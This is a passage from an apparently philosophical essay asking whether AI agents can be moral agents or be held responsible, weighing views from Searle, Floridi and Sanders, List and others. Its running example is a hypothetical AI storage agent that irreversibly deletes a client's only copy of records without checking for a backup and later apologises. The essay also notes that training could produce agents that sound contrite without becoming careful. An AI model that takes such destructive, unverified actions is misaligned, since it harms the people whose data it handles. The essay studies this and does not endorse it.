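The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Keshet says that training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, but never what they refer to. He draws on John Searle's argument that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's *symbol grounding problem*. If a system can connect words only to other words, it is hard to see how any of them could mean something to it. Keshet doesn't think that adding cameras and microphones solves the problem, because these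 models still produce mostly text. Models that write out their reasoning may generate several answers and keep the most consistent one, but he sees this as more statistical selection.

His claim that sampling plays no part in training holds for the first stage, when a model learns to predict human text, but not for the reinforcement learning that developers commonly use next. In that stage, the model samples its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. An agent that checks for backups may do so because its earlier attempts went badly when it didn't check. Such training doesn't give an agent commitments, but the agent has learned from more than the statistics of other people's sentences.

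Keshet answers four objections. The first is that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it has them, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Keshet replies that success in predicting a system this way is no evidence that its states mean anything to it. This seems right, at least if meaning something to the system is more than a pattern in its behaviour, but Dennett would dispute that it is.

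Keshet's reply to functionalists is weaker. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in silicon or neurons. Keshet says that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't give a system meaningful states. But functionalists also care about the causal organisation between inputs and outputs, so his reply mostly addresses a cruder theory that requires only the match.

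Keshet's reply to compatibilists is that models run on statistical correlations and not on reasons. But a process could consist of statistical calculations at one level and respond to reasons at another, much as a chess program both multiplies numbers and defends its queen. The last objection is that models produce good moral arguments. Keshet replies that the same model may output advice to keep promises for one user and a justification for breaking them for another, without treating either answer as binding. People can be inconsistent in this way too, but they usually feel embarrassed when someone points it out.

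If his argument applies to models because they turn inputs into probable outputs, it may also apply to people. Neurons fire with some randomness, and a neuroscientist who knew enough might be able to describe a person as a mapping from everything that has happened to them to the probabilities of their next movements. If such a description ruled out choice, nobody would ever have chosen anything.

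Keshet can avoid this problem because he takes no position on what intentionality consists of and allows that a physical process could have the intrinsic kind. But then "it only computes probabilities" can't be his reason for disqualifying the model. He has to show that the human brain has a point of view and the model doesn't. We each know from our own case that we have one. To argue that the model doesn't, he cites Searle, Harnad and a lack of evidence. That is a respectable position, but philosophers were debating it long before language models existed.

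### Knowing what was in the folder

Most analyses of responsibility require that a person was able to consider the consequences of her act, which takes some knowledge of what she was doing. She must also have had some grasp of right and wrong. Semler points out that toddlers act, but we don't count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts.

The storage agent didn't know that it was deleting the only copy. An employee who hadn't checked wouldn't know either, but we would call her negligent if checking was easy. The agent could have listed the contents and searched for a backup in seconds. Its later statement that it should have checked suggests that it also had the relevant moral information, at least in the sense that a textbook contains information.

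A textbook can contain moral rules without being a moral agent, so moral knowledge must involve more than containing them. Semler says that a moral agent should be able to tell moral rules from mere conventions and to apply concepts in new combinations. Drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler adds that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, put the explanation in her own words, and work out what the same sort of reason implies in a similar case. An agent that had understood its mistake would therefore also hesitate before overwriting a file or cancelling a backup service.

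Véliz doubts that software could ever reliably behave morally, because it would be following imperfect stand-ins for morality. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but there will always be other cases that she didn't list.

Semler answers that this is a problem with rulebooks, which a machine needn't use. Language models mostly don't rely on them. Nobody gave the storage agent a list of wrongs with exceptions, and a capable model can usually explain why a crying child at a clinic is no cause for alarm. But Véliz's worry still applies in another form, because training rewards behaviour that scores well. If the scorers prefer an agent that sounds careful, training may produce one that apologizes well but still doesn't look for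 backups.

Harnad's symbol grounding problem also applies a little differently to agents than to chatbots. For the storage agent, the word "folder" is connected to more than other words, because the agent's command acts on an actual folder and the computer returns the amount of space left. The agent has no comparable contact with clients or with the experience of losing years of work.

### Consciousness

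In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), Kenneth Himma says that dogs and people perform acts, unlike a tree, which doesn't grow its leaves on purpose. In his view, only people can deliberate on reasons. He argues that every element of moral agency presupposes consciousness, meaning inner experience such as feeling pain. Whether there could be an artificial moral agent therefore depends on whether a machine could be conscious.

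This claim is conditional and does not settle whether an AI system is conscious, which no accepted test can determine. If the storage agent is not conscious, then on Himma's view it did not deliberate before the deletion, however much text it produced about the pros and cons. If it is conscious, whether it is a moral agent depends on the other criteria.

Semler's paper is largely a reply to arguments of this kind. It distinguishes experience, or phenomenal consciousness, from access consciousness, which a system has if it can use its information for reasoning, memory and so on. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that it needs experience. Drivers brake without being aware of every press of the pedal. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country packs her passport for Zurich, though there is nothing it feels like to hold that belief. If people can believe,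 intend and act without accompanying experience, a machine might be able to as well.

A defender of Himma can say that all of these people are conscious. The absent-minded driver learned to drive while awake and would start paying attention if a child ran into the road. Semler concedes that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the case that such understanding is possible is therefore partly speculative. Some philosophers count companies as moral agents although no company feels anything, but even companies have conscious people in them.

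Still, Semler's argument requires Himma's side to explain what experience adds to deliberation, rather than just say that human deliberation comes with it. Véliz has a specific answer.

### Knowing what pain is

A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person but has no inner experience. Véliz imagines a moral zombie that gives to charity, insults people and betrays its friends as we do, but never feels guilt, sympathy or pain. She thinks existing algorithms are something like functional moral zombies. They take over some human decisions, such as whom to hire, and feel nothing about the results.

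Véliz imagines a zombie that is standing on your foot and moves when you tell it that it is hurting you. She doubts that it has responded to the reason you gave, since it has no idea what hurting is. People use what she calls an internal moral lab. We imagine what an act would do to somebody, and if the thought makes us wince, we reconsider. Her view follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't motivate us to act morally. For an algorithm, she says, values are at most items on a list with numbers attached. On this view, the storage agent couldn't have minded losing the records, though it may have ranked "avoid data loss" above "finish quickly".

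Other writers have allowed that a machine could work out ethical problems without being conscious, and the philosopher James Moor put such machines in a separate category. Véliz thinks the category is empty, because a machine that cannot feel cannot adequately grasp ethical problems.

Semler replies that much of what we know about pain doesn't come from feeling it. We know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is usually wrong. A moral agent could rely on that knowledge. We also extrapolate far beyond our own experience. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what severe depression is like, and nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet we can see why it might be wrong to hurt one.

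Véliz thinks that having felt some pain is enough to sympathize with kinds we have never felt, as a man can with a woman in labour. Semler reasonably asks why such limited experience should let us understand every other kind. The octopus example may support Véliz more than Semler. People worry about octopuses because they suspect that octopuses feel something like the pain they have felt themselves. Someone who had never felt anything could learn that the rest of us object to pain, but might not understand what we were objecting to.

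Psychopaths are the nearest thing to a real test case, and both sides cite them. Many are intelligent and can describe moral rules accurately, but they feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Semler suggests that they may simply be *bad* moral agents, or that other deficits, such as poor self-control, explain what is wrong. Psychopaths do feel pain, so they can't show that moral agency depends on sentience. Véliz accepts this and says that sentience is necessary but not sufficient.

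She also makes the practical argument that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who built and deployed them may escape blame. That would be a good reason to monitor those people, but it isn't evidence about what the software can understand.

### Where the values came from

Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible for anything, because of how it came to have these capacities.

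One argument about autonomy relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has her secretly brainwashed. Beth now has Ann's values, enjoys her new life, and approves of it whenever she thinks it over. The two women are alike in every relevant mental respect, but Mele says only Ann is autonomous. In his view, Beth's values aren't her own, because somebody else put them there and she can't get rid of them.

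A robot never had earlier values for anyone to override. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil who creates a person with unshakeable values, and he counts those values as compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in this position. Letting the robot learn for itself doesn't avoid the problem, since a robot with no goal would do nothing, including learn. Somebody has to supply its first goal, for instance as a *reward function*, the rule that scores its behaviour during reinforcement learning.

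The storage agent's developer likewise shaped its readiness both to clear space and to be sorry. Anthropic does what the dean did, but openly rather than in secret, when it trains Claude towards a written description of its character.

Genes and parents shape people too, but Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of shaping matters. They describe a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows sick of killing, questions everything he was taught, and becomes a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot shedding what others gave it in this way.

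The reply is weaker than it looks. Mele doesn't require that the source of a compelled value be an agent, as Hakli and Mäkelä themselves stress, so evolution can be a source too. No infant chose to want warmth and company, and few adults could stop wanting them. The mercenary's change of heart must also have drawn on something he didn't choose, such as a horror of suffering. If a compelled value rules out responsibility for every value that develops from it, he isn't responsible for becoming a pacifist. If it doesn't, because he had enough room to reflect and change, then a machine with as much room would meet the condition too.

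So the dean's brainwashing may disqualify Beth without disqualifying everything that has a designer. Hakli and Mäkelä are more careful about this than many who cite them. They say that the right capacities may not be enough, and that they aim to explain a common intuition rather than settle whether robots can be responsible.

### Someone to punish

Holding people responsible usually involves being able to act on it, such as by punishing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro argue that it makes no sense to treat computers as responsible, because computers can't suffer and so can't be punished. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be just for show, because losing your freedom is a punishment only if you value it.

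But we have to decide what to sanction before we ask whether a sanction would hurt the storage agent. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. If the employee reprimands the agent, it may write that it has learned its lesson, but its weights don't change. When she starts a new session the next morning, the agent has no record of the conversation unless someone saved one.

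The same weights that run her agent may also be running thousands of other sessions, for companies whose files are intact. If the developer retrains the model to be more careful, the change reaches all of them. This is a sensible repair, like recalling every car with the same faulty brakes, but it would be a very unfair punishment because nearly all of the copies did nothing wrong. Punishing only the session that deleted the folder isn't possible either, because that session is over.

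Sanctions are easier to apply to an AI agent with persistent memory. Undark (2026) describes OpenClaw, software that lets AI agents keep memories and gives them broad permissions, often for users who don't understand the risks. If the storage agent ran on similar software, it could keep a note about the lost records, read it before every task, and check for backups. The company could restrict this particular agent and see whether it improved.

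That is closer to taking a reproach to heart, but an engineer could delete the note. The note is also a weak basis for guilt because she could paste it into a second agent that had never touched the client's files, and that agent would then "remember" doing wrong and apologize for it.

Perhaps this asks for too much continuity. A man who loses his memory after committing a crime is still the man who did it, and a company can pay a fine long after everyone involved has left. But in both cases, something remains that the sanction can harm. The man can learn what he did and be appalled, and he would rather not spend years in prison. The company has money, and managers who want to keep it. Revoking an AI agent's permission to delete files protects the next client, but it is much less clear that this harms the agent.

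Enzo Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats liability to sanction as part of what a commitment is. He argues that committing yourself to a claim means taking a position among people who can challenge you, penalise you and stop taking your word for things. A model's statements enter our conversations without the model holding any such position. Fenoglio acknowledges research in which models report some of their own internal states, though unreliably. He doesn't think better reports would change anything, because reporting a state accurately doesn't amount to making a promise.

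### What a better model could change

The table applies the criteria to a current agent of the storage kind.

| Criterion | Verdict | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Disputed | It forms plans that guide what it does. Whether a plan is a mental state depends on the theory of mind. |
| Free choice, incompatibilist | Not met | Its variety comes from a random draw, and chance doesn't make a choice its own. |
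| Control, compatibilist | Partly met | Reasons typed into it can change its conduct. Its ownership of that conduct is in doubt. |
| Knowledge | Partly met | It can find out what a folder holds and explain why deleting it was wrong. Whether the words mean anything to it is open. |
| Consciousness | Disputed | No accepted test exists, and philosophers disagree about whether moral agency needs it. |
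| Moral understanding rooted in feeling | Disputed | There is no good evidence that it feels pain, and knowing about pain from the outside may be enough. |
| A history that makes its values its own | Not met, as Hakli and Mäkelä state it | Its developer shaped its values. A strict version of the criterion may also exclude people. |
| A lasting subject that can take a sanction to heart | Not met, or partly met with persistent memory | Its weights don't change in use, many copies share them, and it may have nothing to lose. |

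Greater capability would help an AI system meet the criteria of knowledge and responsiveness to reasons. A more capable agent would look for the backup, understand an oddly worded label, and see that cancelling the backup service is the same mistake in another form. It would also be harder to dismiss talk of its plans as figurative. Current systems can prove major theorems, so nobody should deny that they are moral agents on the ground that they can't reason. But proving theorems doesn't show whether a system cares who gets hurt. Véliz makes a related point with Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

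A system could become more capable without coming closer to meeting the other criteria. A more capable system might or might not be conscious, and we couldn't tell from its test scores. A more skilful developer could set a model's character more precisely, but on Hakli and Mäkelä's view that would count further against its moral agency. They also wonder whether a robot could be too strong and consistent for morality, which matters to people partly because we are weak and have to struggle to do the right thing. Continuity is mostly a design decision, and a developer could already give lasting memory to a model that isn't very capable.

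No benchmark could detect whether a system met Fenoglio's criterion, because the criterion concerns the system's position among people who hold one another to their word. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

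## Theories on which an AI system could be a moral agent

Most of the standard criteria for moral agency concern what goes on inside a system, such as whether it feels pain or means what it writes. Nobody can check these things directly, and some philosophers think a theory of moral agency doesn't need to include them.

### Levels of abstraction

The best-known theory is in Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). It starts from the idea of a *level of abstraction*, a set of features that an observer has chosen to track. For example, suppose three people are discussing a car. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a hobbyist says the engine isn't original, and an economist complains about the price of spare parts. All three describe the car correctly, but each tracks different features. Floridi and Sanders think it makes no sense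 to ask whether something is an agent until we have said which features we are tracking.

At a given level, a thing is an agent if it has three properties:

- **Interactivity:** the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an outside stimulus directly causing the change.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

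One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes. It has a box for each of some 300 positions, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the moves available there. The operator draws a bead at random to choose Menace's move. After a loss, he removes a bead for each move Menace made. After a draw or a win, he adds more beads for those moves, and eventually Menace stops losing.

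Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees a player that is interactive and autonomous but doesn't learn. Over a whole tournament, Menace visibly improves, so it is also adaptive and therefore counts as an agent. But anyone who looks inside the boxes finds a fixed procedure for drawing and replacing beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

On this theory, an agent is a *moral* agent if it is capable of actions that cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to the patient, make decisions and revise their methods when a treatment fails. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the camera doesn't show which is which, so Floridi and Sanders see no reason to count only one as a moral agent.

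They use a threshold to decide whether a moral agent is good or evil. We combine the features that matter into a score and agree on a limit, the *tolerance*:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le \tau$$

Here the $x_i$ are the observed features, $f$ turns them into a score and $\tau$ is the tolerance. An agent is good if all of its actions keep the score within the tolerance, and evil if any action takes the score beyond it. For an email filter, the score could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. People have to choose the tolerance, so the theory still relies on human moral judgement.

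### The storage agent, seen by its user and by an engineer

The AI agent that deleted the client's records is clearly interactive, because it acts on the employee's request and its commands change what is on the disk. It is also autonomous at the level at which the employee observes it, because she types one sentence and it lists the folders, picks one and deletes it without further input. An engineer reading the logs might not call it autonomous, since each step responds to what the computer returned after the previous one.

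Adaptability is harder to establish. If the employee tells the agent to ask before deleting anything, it will probably ask for the rest of the session, as though it had learned a new rule. But its weights haven't changed. Her instruction has only been added to the text that the model processes before each step, much as a bead is added to a matchbox. An agent with persistent memory would seem to learn over months instead of an afternoon, but an engineer who could read its notes would see that the model itself hadn't changed.

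So the employee can correctly call the system an agent at one level while the engineer correctly denies it at another. At the employee's level, the system is also a moral agent because the deletion harmed the client. Whether it is a good one depends on the tolerance someone has set. The agent is evil if the limit is zero irreplaceable files deleted, but it may be good if the limit is one bad deletion in ten thousand.

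Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes moral agency a matter of taste, because some levels suit a purpose better than others. They think a level that leaves out the code is appropriate for commercial software whose users can't see the code. Oddly, this implies that a company could make its program a moral agent by keeping the code secret, and reverse the change by publishing it. The method doesn't favour their conclusion by itself, since *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

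### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software. They say only that an artificial agent can be *accountable*, meaning that it is the source of some good or evil. To be responsible, it would also need the right intentions. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he tried hard not to do it. A rescue dog that finds a missing person is likewise accountable for something good but not responsible, because it thinks it is playing a game.

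This is a much thinner notion than Bovens's, since a system can be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense without explaining anything to anybody.

Floridi and Sanders propose dealing with a harmful agent in steps of increasing severity. People could monitor and modify it, isolate it from the network, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already offer similar options for infected files. The approach is appealing partly because it can be hard to find one person who should answer for what a program does. Large teams write software, often using components of uncertain origin, and some programs change after their release.

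But deleting the storage agent may only be a repair, not a way of holding it accountable. If a faulty cable had corrupted the records, an engineer who threw it away would not be censuring it. Floridi and Sanders come close to conceding this when they compare re-engineering an artificial agent to building higher banks along a river, which doesn't punish the river.

Himma thinks that praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. Holding the storage agent accountable is a problem even without that condition. Someone who is accountable in the ordinary sense can hear the complaint and reply to it, and a good reply can change the outcome. The storage agent could write a reply, but the engineer could delete the agent just as effectively without reading one, so the deletion is a repair. Someone at the company is held accountable when they have to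 explain why the agent had permission to delete client files.

Floridi and Sanders' threshold does cover a case that the word "repair" leaves out, because it can count a system as bad even when the system does exactly what someone asked for. A faulty cable fails at its job, but the storage agent did free up the space. Counting such a system as bad is useful to anyone who has to decide whether to keep using it.

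Alexis Fritz and colleagues argue in *Moral Agency without Responsibility?* (2020) that we should reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings and describe the causal role of computers in other words. The usual definitions support this view because, as Brey notes, they tend to include being morally responsible for one's actions and being able to reason about right and wrong. Without those features, the term covers anything adaptive that can do harm. Floridi and Sanders's examples include a hospital thermostat that adjusts itself to the patients' well-being, and it is hard to see what we learn about the thermostat by putting it in the same category as a nurse. Joanna Bryson shares Véliz's practical worry that the label would let the makers of machines avoid responsibility.

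Floridi and Sanders can reply that we already judge some conduct for which no one is responsible, as parents do with small children. That is true, but parents correct a toddler largely because they expect her to understand the reasons one day.

### Companies as a precedent

Christian List thinks we already deal with responsible agents that have no body or feelings, namely companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argues that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

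List first has to show that a company is an agent. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and political scientists do the same with states. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without such attributions, List says, we have a provisional reason to think they are true, just as physicists have a reason to believe in gravity. This doesn't apply to every group, since nobody needs to attribute a goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street.

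He then discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the legal proceedings didn't assign anyone as much responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. List and other theorists of group agency would have held the company itself responsible, as well as any individuals at fault.

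List doesn't infer that something is responsible from the fact that it would be convenient to blame it. A hurricane can wreck a town without anybody being at fault, and the hurricane still isn't responsible. He requires three things of an agent that is fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
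- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control required for choosing between its options.

A company might meet the first condition by having an ethics committee and a compliance department that can stop a project. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a company *conversable*, meaning that outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get moral reasons in reply.

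The storage agent does fairly well on knowledge and control, since it could have looked inside the folder and left it alone. The client could also tell it why the deletion was wrong and get a sensible answer, which would have been harder with the systems List had in mind in 2021, when he wrote that AI was still far from moral agency. But List also requires an appropriate response. A company that accepts a criticism can change its procedures, whereas the storage agent normally keeps nothing from one session to the next.

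One objection is that we can reason with a company only because people work there. List replies that it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons, as long as it does so as a whole. A machine would have no human members, so it would need some other mechanism for responding to reasons. He admits that such a mechanism is difficult to build, but sees no reason in principle why it couldn't work.

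That is a reasonable answer about understanding, but it helps less with sanctions. Sanctions work on a company because the people in it want to keep its money. List suggests that an AI system could be backed by assets or insurance, so that it or its legal representatives could pay compensation. This would help the client, which may be a good reason to require insurance. But whoever paid for the policy would bear the loss, and the storage agent would have no more reason to be careful than before.

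Another difference, according to List, is that people make up a company but only design an AI system and set it going, so the system could become more independent of people than any company is. He compares its designers to parents, who aren't normally responsible for what their grown-up children do. The comparison is imperfect because designers, unlike parents, can retrain what they made after a complaint and run a thousand copies of it for paying customers.

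A simpler way to apply List's theory to the deleted records is to treat the storage agent as part of the company that deployed it, like a department. The company is already a group agent, it is conversable, and it has a bank account. In the opening talk of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), David Storrs-Fox discussed the general question of whether a group made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

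List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. If the objection is right, the people behind a system will have to answer for it in most cases, and it won't matter much in practice whether a machine could do so in principle.

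### Free will without mystery

The control that List requires sounds a lot like free will, which he has since argued AI could also have. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says that something has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. He tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether our best explanation of its behaviour assumes that it does.

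The difficulty for a computer seems to be having alternatives. If a developer turns off the random sampling, the storage agent's exact state determines its next word, and the agent can't do anything else. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The description "It wants to free up space and has found four large folders" fits many slightly different states of the machine. In some of these states the agent goes on to delete something, and in others it asks the employee a question. At the level of goals and options, the agent could therefore do either, even if each exact state has only one outcome. List makes the same argument about humans and their brains.

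He explains control with a vote in a committee. A member's intention to vote "yes" controls her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. The storage agent's goal of freeing up space passes the first test but may fail the second, because in similar circumstances the agent might have asked first. Its plan to remove the largest folder is a better candidate for control, because once the agent had written the plan down, it would probably have carried it out in most similar situations.

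Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, thinks that some AI agents already qualify. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) considers language models that developers have combined with memory and planning, so that they set goals, break them into steps and adjust their tactics. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. He found that both seemed to meet all three conditions. He told ZME Science that when something meets them, "we can’t but conclude that it has free will".

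Since one of his two cases is fictional, the study is mainly about what the definition implies. Anyone who accepts the definition should probably accept the result for Voyager, but whether to accept the definition is a harder question.

List is reluctant to attribute free will to a chess computer. He says that we can explain its moves equally well, and perhaps more simply, by a rule that assigns one next move to every position. But the rule is to make whichever move scores best by the program's objective, and he admits in a footnote that this might not eliminate talk of choice. He would attribute free will to an AI system so complex that it is no longer practical to explain its behavior without referring to goals and choices. This implies that a system could lose its free will if better tools for inspecting it made explanations without them practical.

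List can avoid this conclusion because he treats a good explanation as *evidence* of free will. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but losing the licence doesn't remove the ability. The distinction is sensible, but it means that a useful way of talking about the storage agent can't settle whether the agent has free will.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for conflating functional autonomy with responsibility. This seems a little unfair, since he says explicitly that moral responsibility requires moral thinking as well as free will, and that an animal may have free will without moral responsibility. Still, his readers could easily confuse the two, because people usually bring up free will when they want to know whom to blame.

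### Responsible in some senses only

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single answer. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard draws on recent theories of responsibility to argue that we can hold machines responsible in some of the ways we hold people responsible, but not all. For example, if we follow Shoemaker in dividing responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability, the storage agent might be responsible in some of these senses but not others.

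If the agent deletes without checking in most tests, carelessness is a stable part of its character, so the deletion is attributable to the agent. It is answerable to the extent that we can ask why it chose that folder and criticise its reasons, provided the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the deletion. Accountability is the hardest of the three to apply, because the client's anger would demand that the agent take her interests seriously, and there is little sign that it has any regard for her that could fall short.

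The split verdict is more informative than a yes or a no, but the two easier senses may be easier only because we have weakened them. A person's careless streak reflects on her partly because dealing with it is up to her, whereas the developer can remove the agent's carelessness in the next version. A defender of the split verdict could reply that this is what responsibility amounts to for a machine, but then an engineer would learn little more from hearing the agent called "responsible" than from hearing it called "unreliable".

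### Going by appearances

Like Floridi and Sanders, Mark Coeckelbergh wants to avoid questions about hidden mental states, but he thinks their account replaces one hidden reality with another. Ordinary people deal with what appears to them, not with "state transitions" or other people's minds. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) proposes that we start from those appearances.

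Coeckelbergh argues mainly from how we judge other people. A court can't observe a defendant's free will directly, so it reconstructs what happened, watches how the defendant behaves, and tries to imagine being in the defendant's position. If this is enough for people, he says, we should apply the same standard to machines. On his view, something that appears to be a moral agent has *virtual* moral agency, and we may hold it virtually responsible to the extent that it appears to be one.

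Virtual responsibility justifies only virtual blame and punishment. A robot would only have to look unhappy when we scolded it, not suffer. Coeckelbergh himself doubts that such punishment would do any good and worries that it would make society less humane. In 2009, he thought that no existing robot looked like a moral agent, and that we should blame users and designers until one did.

That condition is easier to meet now. In its writing, the storage agent appears to weigh options, recognise that it did wrong and regret it. On Coeckelbergh's theory it may have some virtual responsibility, although nobody has shown that it regrets anything.

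The comparison with courts is weaker than it looks. A judge can't be certain what a defendant was thinking, but she has good evidence that he thinks and feels, since he has the same kind of body and brain as she does. His apology is evidence of regret partly because people who apologize usually feel some. A language model learned to write apologies from people who were sorry, so its apology is much weaker evidence of regret. Developers can also make a system sound more contrite if customers like it. Coeckelbergh recognizes that designers choose how a machine appears, but the companies making that choice are often the ones that may have to answer for the harm.

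David Gunkel has a related view, that a thing gains moral standing through our relationships with it. We usually try to establish what a thing is before deciding how we ought to treat it, but he thinks that in practice the order is often reversed. His work is mostly about whether robots could have rights, so it is a theory of moral patients more than of moral agents. But it also helps explain agency, since a company that has worked with the same AI agent for a year, given it a name and argued with it about deadlines will find it natural to expect the agent to answer for its actions.

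A problem for relational views is that people can be wrong about whom to include. Slave owners lived alongside slaves for centuries without granting them equal standing, and it would be absurd to conclude that the slaves lacked it. To criticise how a society treats someone, we have to point to something about them that the society has overlooked, such as their capacity to suffer. Relational theorists can appeal to better relationships, but they then need to explain what makes those relationships better, which is hard to do without mentioning what the other party is like.

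### People behind the system

In *Beyond Personhood*, Jessica Dai (2024) argues that we should stop treating AI as an ethical agent altogether. Dai describes two kinds of agency. A *mechanistic* agent takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of a goal, while a *volitional* agent actively makes decisions that accord with its own desires. Dai thinks AI may be a mechanistic agent but can't be a volitional one.

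In her view, much research on the ethics of language models takes the mechanistic idea for granted. Researchers give a model moral dilemmas, such as whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent a deadly explosion, and compare its answers with people's. This approach suggests that the ideal model would simulate a perfectly ethical person. No such person exists, and it is unclear what we can learn from a model's answer to one dilemma about any other situation.

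Dai argues that AI is not a *moral* agent even on the mechanistic idea. She uses conditions from a book by List and Pettit, which are close to List's own: the agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge it, and have relevant control. She says a language model might represent moral judgements in great detail and still lack control over many of the harms people worry about.

This argument works well for a chatbot that can only produce text, but the storage agent could act on its judgement by leaving the folder alone. Dai's point still applies to the agent's permissions, the missing backup and the decision to let it work unsupervised, because the agent had no control over them.

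Dai proposes that we view AI as the outcome of *political* processes, in which people with conflicting aims, each deserving respect, have to settle what happens. Somebody decided, directly or through a choice of training data, how often an agent should interrupt its user with questions. Users like fewer interruptions and clients like to keep their records, but only the users were customers. On this approach, we would ask whether the decision was legitimate as well as whether it was correct. The storage agent can't answer these questions, however well it explains its choice of folder. A defender of List could accept all this and add that the agent's own conduct still needs assessing, since two systems produced by the same process might behave very differently.

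### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Knowing more about AI systems could settle some of these disputes. Researchers can vary an agent's circumstances to find out whether its moral judgements guide what it does or only what it writes afterwards. Whether the agent meets List's first condition depends partly on the result. Whether a machine with no people inside it can respond to reasons as reliably as a well-run company is an engineering question. Whether software can feel shame is also a factual question, though nobody has a test for it.

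Other disputes would remain even if we learned for certain that the storage agent feels nothing and that it understood its task well enough to have known it should check the folder. Floridi and Sanders would still call it accountable, because it was the source of the loss, and Himma would still say that accountability makes no sense for a thing without feelings. They use the word for different purposes. Floridi and Sanders use it to identify the thing that needs changing, while Himma uses it for praise and censure, which have a point only if the recipient can care about them. List wants a party that outsiders can argue with and that can pay for the damage. Coeckelbergh wants to understand how people already treat things that seem to be somebody, and Dai wants to know whether those who shaped a system had the right to make the choices they did.

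Floridi and Sanders's sense of "moral agent" is enough for an engineer who wants to prevent another deletion, but not for the client, who wants an explanation and compensation.

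## Arguments over whether AI leaves harms that no one answers for

The client who lost her records may never get an explanation or compensation if nobody had enough control over the storage agent to answer for what it did. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which blame seems called for although it wouldn't be fair to blame anyone. The argument that AI creates such gaps has three premises and a conclusion:

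1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who make and use a learning system lack this control and foresight for some of the things it does.
3. The system isn't a moral agent, so it wouldn't be fair to blame the system either.
4. So there are some harms for which it isn't fair to blame anyone.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced the term and mainly defended premise 2. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons and also defended premise 3 by arguing that nobody can punish a machine.

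### How the makers lose control

In ordinary software, a programmer writes every instruction, so when something goes wrong, someone can find the faulty line and ask why it is there. Matthias describes how newer methods remove this ability step by step. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large table of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, so engineers have to test the network to find out what it has learned. If the system keeps learning after its release, the numbers change and the tests go out of date. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so mistakes are a normal part of its operation. If it is an agent that works out of its maker's sight, the maker may not hear about a mistake until long afterwards.

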